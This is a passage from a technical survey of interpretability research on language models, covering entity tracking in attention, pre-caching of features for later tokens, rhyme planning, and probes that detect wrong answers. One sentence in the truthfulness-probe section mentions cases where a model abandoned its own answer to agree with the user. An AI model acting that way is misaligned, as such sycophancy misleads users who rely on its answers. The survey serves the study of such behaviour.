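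In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested the match inside the attention heads. In one of their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the model has to predict what is in Box R after R and S swap contents. The researchers selected heads that determine where the final colon attends, and estimated the directions that separate one binding ID from another in the queries and keys. They then shifted the query at the colon, the keys in the story, or both. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right pair, so positive numbers mean a shift toward the wrong pair.

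| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts. A shift of 2.66 makes the ratio about 14 times larger, and shifting both the query and the keys cancels the effect. Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern only weakly. In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirects attention but shifting the query does little, so the two shifts don't cancel. Every attention score in these models still depends on the query, so perhaps the average difference between queries failed to capture the label. Oh and Demberg caution that their method may miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly or spreads over several directions.

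### Before and after the lookup

The result of probing the final colon depends on the layer. In Llama-3-70B, moving the colon's state at layers 34 to 52 from one prompt to another transfers the correct drink's place in the order, but not its name. A probe trained on these layers to name the drink would probably fail, while a probe for "first" or "second" should succeed. After layer 56, a probe for the name should succeed too. Its failure at layer 45 would be weak evidence that the model can't answer, because "coffee" is still at its own position and the colon already has the pointer to it.

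Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, measured how selectively the final position encodes the contents of the box being asked about. They gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. The prompts ended in phrases such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained linear probes on the last token. Probes that predicted whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box were almost 90 percent accurate, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Probes that predicted which box each object was in were less than 30 percent accurate, compared with about 12 percent by chance.

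If the prompt ends with "Box 2 contains the" instead, the last token gathers the contents of Box 2, so the second result alone does not show that the model had lost track of the other boxes. Testing what the model can retrieve therefore requires asking about each box or intervening on the states where the text describes it.

The failed probes rule out one simple account, in which the model keeps an up-to-date list of all boxes at the newest token in a form that a linear probe can read. Tang and colleagues also couldn't decode the updated contents of a box from the instructions that changed them. The model may never assemble a complete list anywhere, and may instead combine the separate statements when it reaches the question.

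### Longer lists

With only two or three pairs, a model can find the right one from their order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of linked words in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It distinguishes three kinds of pointer at the last prompt token. A positional pointer specifies the group's place in the list, a lexical pointer specifies the word in the question, and a reflexive pointer refers directly to the answer's own token.

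Reflexive pointers are necessary because attention cannot read later tokens. For the question "Who has the coffee?", the answer is "Carla", but the state at "Carla" cannot record the coffee, which comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "Carla" at "coffee", retrieve it when the question mentions coffee, and follow it back to the name.

To separate the three, the researchers patched the last prompt token between lists that give a different answer for each kind of pointer. Their design works as follows if the story has four people. In the original prompt, Bob has beer, Carla coffee, Mia milk and Tom tea, and the question is about Tom. In the other prompt, Carla has beer, Bob milk, Mia coffee and Tom tea, and the question is about Bob. After the patch, the original run should give one of these answers:

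- "coffee" if the state points to the second group
- "beer" if it points to Bob
- "milk" if it points to the token "milk"

The model would also answer "milk" if the copied state already held the word itself. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not occur in the original list. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make Gemma 2 2B produce that word, but patching one layer later did. The earlier state thus held a pointer that had nothing to refer to in the original text.

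In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20 percent of outcomes in the middle. In the middle, the positional signal spread over neighboring groups, and the lexical and reflexive pointers were much sharper. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same contrast between the edges and the middle in Gemma 2 2B.

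Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the pointers in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(x) × [i = x] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, x and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to. N is a bell curve centered on p, with a width σ(p) that depends on p. A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B, the predicted answer probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A predictive model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

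The researchers also trained linear probes to read the group's place in the list from the last token. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart, but the middle groups overlapped, especially in longer lists. When a probe for position fails, the model may therefore be relying on another pointer.

The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as a 20-group list changed the balance of pointers only slightly. But with much more padding, at 10,000 tokens, the lexical pointer had weakened, and the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

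### When the contents change

If Bob and Carla trade drinks, a model could immediately update its links between people and drinks, or it could account for the trade only when it answers a question. Oh and Demberg's results support the second possibility. In Gemma 2 9B, patching the full stop after the swap instruction affected only the box that the instruction named as the reference, while patching the final colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model apparently keeps the original links and redirects the lookup when it answers.

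This approach has a weakness when an object is removed. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" changes the model's state at "jar" in a way that makes it less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. The state at the box number also records the removal, but erasing that record did not make the model name the object again.

This predicts a mistake when the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. Nothing should change, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the mark at "hat" in the best single layer restored the hat in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's. A researcher who looked only at the last prompt token would see that the model failed to name the hat but would miss the cause, which lies at the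 word "hat" in the earlier instruction.

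## Information stored for later words in board games and rhymes

In the sentence "Carla fills a cup with coffee", models store a label at "coffee" that links the drink to Carla. The next token is a full stop, and predicting it does not require that label. Models are trained only to predict the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why they would learn to store the label.

Training reduces the total prediction error over all positions, so an error at the end of a story can change what the model learns to compute at the beginning.

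### Three sources of a feature

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split this training signal exactly into three parts. The signal is a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the error. Take one hidden state, h(i, l). Let L(j) be the error in predicting the token after position j, and let L_stop(j) be the same error with h(i, l) treated as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. The parts are

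direct = ∇L(i) − ∇L_stop(i)

pre-cached = Σ over j > i of [∇L(j) − ∇L_stop(j)]

shared = Σ over all j of ∇L_stop(j)

When the three are added together, the L_stop terms cancel and leave the full gradient.

At "coffee", the direct part rewards recognizing that the sentence may be complete. The pre-cached part rewards storing the link to Carla, because this reduces an error at a later position. The shared part does not pass through this hidden state, but it still affects what the model computes here because the model uses the same weights at every position. Training the weights to compute something useful at one position tends to make the model compute it at other positions too, even if it doesn't help there.

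To measure how much each part contributes to a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model and fit a linear probe with direction w. They then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step they compare the current hidden state, h, with the finished model's, h*:

R = ½ [w · h(i, l) − w · h*(i, l)]²

The influence of each part is the amount by which it reduces R, added up over the whole run.

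They first tested the idea on two toy tasks, each beginning with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the sequence continues with the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it continues with the token that most often followed "A" in the random part. A model can solve the second task by marking every token right after an "A" in one layer and reading the marked tokens in the next. During the random part, neither the running count nor the marks help predict the next token.

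The researchers could turn off pre-caching by blocking gradients between positions, and turn off weight sharing by using separate weights before and after the tenth token. In both tasks, the feature was hardest to read with probes in the random part when both were off. All versions solved Majority with at least 96 percent accuracy. On Conditioned Majority, the models with pre-caching reached 99 to 100 percent, but those without it reached only 76 percent. The mark never helps predict the next token, so without pre-caching the first layer gets no training signal to make it.

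The measurements of influence showed that pre-caching clearly drove the model to learn the marks when it had separate weights, but they showed no clear pattern with ordinary shared weights. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the model with shared weights had found a less robust shortcut.

### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping the opponent's discs they enclose. OthelloGPT usually refers to a transformer trained on lists of moves without being shown the board or given the rules. Earlier studies found that probes can recover the state of the board from its hidden states, but later studies found this representation fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves.

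Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on about five million random games. They counted a disc as relevant if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves. Probes decoded relevant discs better than irrelevant ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient. A positive value means that part helped the model learn to represent the disc.

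| Part of the gradient | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part has no clear effect on irrelevant discs, which explains why the model represents them less well, and the other two parts explain why it represents them at all. This fits both sets of earlier findings, and it means that a probe at the latest move is less accurate for discs that matter only for later moves.

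Pre-caching seems to be the smaller of the two remaining influences. Much of the information about irrelevant discs may be in the hidden states because the same weights compute relevant discs elsewhere, so finding it there does not show that the model stored it for later use. The intervals come from a single trained model, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and the results varied considerably between positions in the game.

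### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The term pre-caching comes from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), which contrasts it with a second explanation, breadcrumbs. A model pre-caches if it computes something at one position that only helps later. It leaves breadcrumbs if the features that best predict the next token also happen to help at later positions. Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, the test that blocks gradients between positions. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but training does not reward it for storing information there for later use, so any large loss of performance points to pre-caching.

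They first built a task that requires it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x(n) and a switch z(n), which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y(n) = z(n) × [sin 10x(n−1) + … + sin 10x(n−10)] + (1 − z(n)) × x(n)

The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, but computing it right away saves a lot of work later. With p = 0.01, each sine has about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. Linear probes showed that the ordinary two-layer model still computed it right away. That model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

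In language, by contrast, most of the benefit of earlier positions remained without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 64-token texts. The loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic model, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the text grew.

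In the larger Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training hurt performance more as model size increased. Wu and colleagues started these runs from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the comparison is less clean than with GPT-2. They also found signs that computation on filler tokens in multiplication depends on pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. A difference in method may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues let later errors train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, and blocked the gradient only beyond that point. Rofin and colleagues blocked it at the keys and values, which also gives the model less training in how to read earlier positions. Myopic training hardly harmed grammatical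 features, such as whether a word is a noun, but pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

For a finished model, Rofin and colleagues estimate the balance by removing a feature at position i and measuring how much the model's predictions change. With d(j) as the change in the prediction of token j,

Q = [d(i+2) + d(i+3) + …] / d(i+1)

A high Q means that a feature mostly affects later predictions. Among the 14,565 features a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma 2 2B, those with the highest Q were mostly related to code. One feature for class and method definitions had a Q of over 13,000, measured over a short stretch of following text. Features with very low Q were often related to code too.

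The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state. Features with a high Q contributed less to this map than features with a low Q. Decoding upcoming words from one position may therefore reveal mostly breadcrumbs, while the features that matter most for later predictions are harder to find this way.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

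A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether a model stores information for later words, because the second line has to end in a rhyme with the first. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's main example, in which the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

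Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and stands in for the model's MLPs. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found active features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at that position, the model tended to write a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also inject a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, and make the line end in that word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

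"Rabbit" was already a candidate at the line break, and it helped to bring about the words "like a starving". An analyst who reads only "starving", the last token before the rhyme, would miss this. The logit lens would probably show "rabbit" rising in the upper layers at that token, and the analyst could easily conclude that the model chose the word there, because a starving animal that wants a carrot is likely to be a rabbit. An intervention at "starving" might still change the last word, but it comes too late to show what shaped the rest of the line.

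The study is based on a few examples from a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat it directly. Several groups have looked for the same behavior in open models.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used steering instead of a transcoder to test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states from 85 first lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

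The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test this across many couplets, the researchers removed the first line and the final rhyme, then had the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with. The results were about as good for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

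A similar test used questions whose answers take either "a" or "an", such as "a heart" and "an eye". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question toward the other noun also shifted the article. Information about the noun was therefore already affecting the output one word before the noun appeared.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can read from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with what the models use. Linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word more accurately than probes at the first word of the second line. The difference was clear in the largest model of each family and reached 38 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B.

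They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the states at one position, in all layers at once, from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other word.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
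|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes find rhyme information at the line break, but replacing it has no effect. These models evidently get the sound from the rhyme word itself. In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the rhyme word lost most of its effect around layer 30, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. Replacing only what these heads had read from the rhyme word changed the rhyme in 57 percent of cases.

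In Maar and colleagues' tests, patching positions after the line break never changed the rhyme in any model. An analyst who follows only the newest token through the start of the second line could therefore conclude that the model has stored no rhyme, even though the rhyme sound is still available one or two tokens before the line begins. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the rhyme word and the line break from every position in the second line, but affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. In four examples, restoring the steered outputs of these heads alone reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering.

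The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Both find that the last word of the first line matters in nearly all models and that Gemma 3 27B also uses the line break. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B. The groups disagree on what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because steering the rhyme word also changes the words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui look for a representation that the model builds after reading the rhyme word and then uses, and find one in a single model.

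Steering at "fright" changes the model's representation of the sound it has to match, which would change the second line whether or not the model had already selected a word. The shift in the earlier words does show that the sound affects what the model writes well before the end of the line. Evidence that a model has selected a particular word in advance is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features represented individual words. Ma and Rui's patching results also rest on only five pairs of lines, so their percentages are rough, but the difference between 67 percent and almost zero is too large to be explained by the small sample.

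### Probes and mutual information

Rhymes have a known place and a known sound, which makes them easy to look for. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, wanted a measure of planning that does not depend on choosing a target and training a probe to predict it. They compressed the hidden states of a whole prompt into one of 256 codes, and the last-layer state at each later token into one of 64 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the two, which is the amount that knowing one code tells you about the other:

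I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In the second, the prompt listed the connections in a small graph, and the model wrote a path from node 1 to node 2. Here the information stayed high for later steps. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's states shared more information with the second than with the first, as if the model worked backward from the goal.

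The researchers also trained probes, small two-layer networks that received all the prompt's hidden states. The probes clearly beat guessing only on the immediate next token, and their accuracy on later tokens hardly changed with distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a probe's score depends too much on how hard its target is to predict. A probe can perfectly predict a target that is always zero, even though its input shares no information with that target. If a target instead equals a random digit half the time and zero otherwise, it shares about 1.66 bits with that digit, yet a probe given the digit will often be wrong. This warning about raw scores is fair, but researchers can address much of the problem by comparing each probe with a baseline that has no access to the hidden states.

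The comparison shows less about planning than it seems to. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report probes only for the grammar, where mutual information also faded quickly, and not for the path-finding task, where it stayed high. Their results therefore include no case in which mutual information revealed a distant plan that a probe had missed.

Mutual information also doesn't show that the model has computed a plan. The prompt contains the whole graph, so a hidden state that only records part of it will share information with later steps. The researchers partly addressed this with graphs that contain two correct paths and at least one decoy that doesn't reach the goal. The states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unwritten correct path as with a decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. This suggests the model distinguishes useful paths from useless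 ones before it answers. However, a state that only records which nodes are connected to the goal would also share more information with correct paths, because decoys aren't connected to it.

Both methods used every position of the prompt, so neither shows how much the last prompt token holds by itself. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, probed single positions. They trained models on children's stories, then used linear probes on the last layer's hidden state to predict tokens 1 to 20 places ahead. For some of the models, training also required a small network to predict the next position's hidden state from the current hidden state and the next token. Probes on these models predicted distant tokens better than probes on an ordinary model, with no loss of accuracy on the next token.

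Ordinary training thus leaves a vector with less information about later words than it could hold. Teoh and colleagues explain that attention can retrieve earlier tokens when needed, so training doesn't push the model to summarize the text at each position. Their probes also read only the last layer, which later positions can't attend to, so the probes can miss information that an ordinary model stores for later words in lower layers.

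## Detecting wrong answers from different tokens

Many error detectors read the last generated token, although training does little to make a model encode there whether an answer earlier in the reply was right. In October 2024, Orgad and colleagues compared probes at this token with probes at the answer's tokens, and found that those at the answer usually work better.

### The tokens that carry the answer

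The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic problems, film reviews and sentences with a pronoun to resolve. The models could write freely, so a reply might begin "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whereas many earlier studies had made the model answer immediately. The researchers labeled each reply as correct or wrong and trained a linear probe to predict the label from one vector per reply. They used separate validation data to choose the best layer for each position.

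The exact answer tokens are those whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. In the example, they are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives each probe's AUROC, which is the probability that the probe rates a random wrong reply as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

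| Model and dataset | Last prompt token | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias (pronouns) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias (pronouns) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
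| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Wrong answers were easier to detect from the last exact answer token than from the last generated token in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain across all 40 was 0.09. The gain varied a lot. It was 0.32 for the base Llama model on Winobias, but only 0.02 for the instruction-tuned Llama on TriviaQA and 0.01 for the base Mistral model. On questions about film roles, detection was slightly worse at the exact answer for both base models.

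For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, even the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, was a better predictor of whether the reply would be correct than the hidden state at the last generated token.

Probes at every token of the reply showed a similar pattern for nearly all models and datasets. The signal was strong right after the prompt, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to the model's general ability to answer the question. It weakened over the opening words, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again near the end but stayed below that peak. Words such as "The capital of Connecticut is" can introduce a right or a wrong answer, which may be why the signal weakens there. At "Hartford", the hidden state can reflect both the question and the answer for the first time.

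The evidence may be spread more evenly in replies that need several steps of reasoning. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on such replies to exam questions, and its AUROC rose steadily as it received more of the reply, but only by 0.049 in total between the first 5 percent of the tokens and the full reply.

### What the comparison shows

To find the answer tokens in replies to open questions, Orgad and colleagues searched for the known correct answer. If the reply didn't contain it, they prompted Mistral 7B Instruct to copy out the short answer, and dropped the question if this failed five times. The procedure differed between right and wrong replies, so if the two methods place the end of an answer slightly differently, a probe could detect that difference instead of the error. This can't explain the whole effect, because tasks with a fixed set of possible answers used simple rules for all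 replies. On the film reviews, where the answer is a sentiment label, probing the exact answer still beat probing the last generated token by 0.03 to 0.15.

In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models could extract short answers from their own replies 95 to 99 percent of the time. Wang, Cao and colleagues therefore overstate what is needed when they object that finding the exact answer requires either the correct answer, which a detector doesn't have, or a second model, which adds computation. Extraction does still add computation, because it requires another run of a model.

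Wang, Cao and colleagues instead read the last token of the first generated sentence, which a simple rule can find. This consistently worked better than reading the last generated token. They found that long replies often end in repetition, contradictions or a change of subject, which makes the final hidden state noisier. The last token therefore works less well partly because of what the model writes after the answer. Earlier studies also disagree about whether the last prompt token or the last answer token is more informative, so *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of replies in a mixture of Hindi and English, reads both.

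Detectors that use no hidden states also work better when restricted to the answer tokens. One such detector uses the lowest probability the model gave to any token it wrote. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.59 over the whole reply and 0.74 over the exact answer tokens. A free-form reply contains many unlikely words unrelated to its accuracy. For the base Mistral model, this detector reached 0.85 at the exact answer, about the same as the probe's 0.84, so the probe's advantage over simple probabilities also depends on the model.

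A probe could score well just by recognizing hard questions. To test whether their probe did more, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each question and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. With Mistral 7B Instruct, this gave 70 percent accuracy on Math, compared with 55 percent for the model's usual reply and 57 percent for the most frequent of the 30 answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe selected Blaenavon, the correct answer. A probe at the last prompt token would have scored all 30 replies the same. On TriviaQA, however, the base Mistral model was right 62 percent of the time with the probe and 63 percent without it.

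### Probes that fail on other tasks

A probe that reads the right token may still fail on new tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the datasets it had not seen in training. Most scored above 0.5, but few did much better than a detector that uses only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models represent several distinct kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports this view with sparse probes, which can use only a few components of the hidden state. Probes for different tasks used almost entirely different components.

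In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out a gap in this argument. If a probe trained on one task fails on another, the training may have missed a direction that works for both. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or ethics, worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, including these cases.

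The prompt also affects how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on arithmetic statements transferred better to factual ones when the prompt told the model to judge whether a statement was true, but they still failed on harder tasks. A developer who wants to use an exact-answer probe should therefore train it on the kinds of questions users will ask.

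### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that an error detector needs information from the question for only some replies, even though the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. "Columbia", for example, is the right answer to "What is the capital of South Carolina?" but the wrong answer to most other questions. They studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, on four sets of factual questions: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

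They first trained a probe on the hidden states of layer k. Then they ran the same texts again and blocked all later tokens from attending to the key tokens of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina", in layers 1 to k. With z as the probe's verdict in the normal run and z′ as its verdict after the block, they sorted each case by a simple rule:

question-anchored if z′ ≠ z

answer-anchored if z′ = z

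The probe's estimated probability of an error changed substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. This partly follows from the rule, since a verdict can't flip unless the probability changes, but blocking random question tokens had much less effect. The verdict also flipped far more often in question-anchored cases when the researchers replaced the question's subject with one from another question. Removing the question and running the model on the reply alone mainly affected these cases too.

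The model's answers were more accurate in question-anchored cases. On PopQA, these cases also tended to involve better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues suggest that the truthfulness signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model knows a fact, and that it comes from patterns in the answer itself when the fact is obscure.

Some of this could also arise if the probe tends to return "wrong" whenever information about the question is missing. Replies it had already classified as wrong would then keep that classification and count as answer-anchored, and such replies are more common for obscure facts. The two further tests don't rule this out, because a "wrong" classification would probably stay the same in those tests too.

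The same split appeared with probes at the last token of the reply, so it isn't specific to the exact answer. It also appeared at the token just before the exact answer, where the hidden state cannot yet reflect that answer. The signal there in answer-anchored cases must come from something else, such as the rest of the question or the opening words of the reply.

The distinction is useful for detection whatever its explanation. From the ordinary hidden state, without any blocking, a second probe could predict which group a case belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three models. Luo and colleagues used its estimate π, the probability that a case is question-anchored, to combine two specialized error probes:

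P(wrong) = π × P_Q(wrong) + (1 − π) × P_A(wrong)

For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, this raised AUROC from 0.702 for an ordinary exact-answer probe to 0.746. Combining the specialized probes at random gave an AUROC of 0.666.

A second method strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden state. It multiplies the attention weights by

1 + π × α_Q − (1 − π) × α_A

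where α_Q and α_A are learned numbers. This reached 0.791 in the same test. Over six models and all four datasets, it beat the ordinary probe by 0.052 on average, with gains from 0.019 to 0.116. Some of the improvement may come simply from having more parameters to train. The researchers also relied on GPT-4o to find the key tokens in the question and the answer, so their method has the same practical cost as exact-answer probing.

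### Letting the detector choose the tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, avoid this step by training the detector to find the relevant tokens itself. It gives every token a score f, then averages the k highest scores in the reply. For a reply of l tokens, k is one tenth of l, rounded down, plus 1. Training needs only a label for the whole reply. With F_wrong and F_right as the averages for a wrong and a correct reply, the loss is

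1 − |F_wrong| + |F_right| + [f(i) − f(i−1)]²

The first three terms raise the highest scores in wrong replies and lower the highest scores in correct ones. The last term keeps the scores of neighboring tokens similar. The table compares this method with detectors that always read the same token.

| Model and dataset | Average reply length | First generated token | Last generated token | Adaptive selection |
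|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 10 tokens | 0.849 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | 13.5 tokens | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, SQuAD | 15 tokens | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 17.5 tokens | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.826 |

Adaptive selection beat the last token every time, but only by 0.007 to 0.030. The replies were short, so the last token was never far from the answer. The advantage could be larger in long replies, though these four results don't show a steady increase with length. The detector also used a measure of how much six sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning. Without this measure, the AUROC for Llama on TriviaQA fell from 0.897 to 0.854, a much larger drop than switching to the last token caused.

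With more detailed labels, a detector can also mark where the error is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a probe on replies with labels for individual names, dates and other entities. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Part of the training loss therefore uses the highest token score within each entity, which trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token of a wrong entity and low scores to all tokens of a correct one.

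Wang, Liu and colleagues report a far larger benefit from reading several tokens. Their detector reached 85 to 89 percent accuracy when it checked overlapping windows of four tokens, compared with 51 to 53 percent at the last token. These numbers deserve little weight because other groups detect errors quite well at the last token, where this detector was close to chance, and because a table of transfer results in the same paper lists identical figures for two different models.

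### The first wrong token

In July 2025, Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined how detectable each token is within a false passage. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which annotators had marked the false passages. For four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they recomputed the model's probabilities for each token and measured their entropy:

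H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy distinguished the first token of a false passage from true text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Half of the false passages were longer than about six to eight tokens, so this method misses most of the false text. Even for first tokens, results varied considerably between replies.

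A likely reason is that the first part of a wrong name makes the rest predictable. A model may spread probability across several names before it starts writing one, but once it has written the first part of a wrong name, it can assign high probability to the tokens that complete it.

Orgad and colleagues found the opposite for their probes, which worked better at the last token of the exact answer than at the first. The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Entropy comes from the output distribution at the preceding position, so it reflects uncertainty before the model writes the token. A probe at the end of the answer reads a hidden state that can reflect the whole answer. Snel and Oh expect hidden states to show an even stronger difference between first and later tokens, but they tested only output probabilities.

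## What punctuation and chat-template tokens hold

The last generated token is often a full stop, and the last prompt token in a chat model is usually a template token. These tokens mean little by themselves, so a researcher who analyzes one of them relies on the information attention has brought there from earlier tokens. Experiments since 2023 show that these tokens can hold a lot of information, but that tokens only a few places apart can hold different information.

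### Sentiment at commas and names

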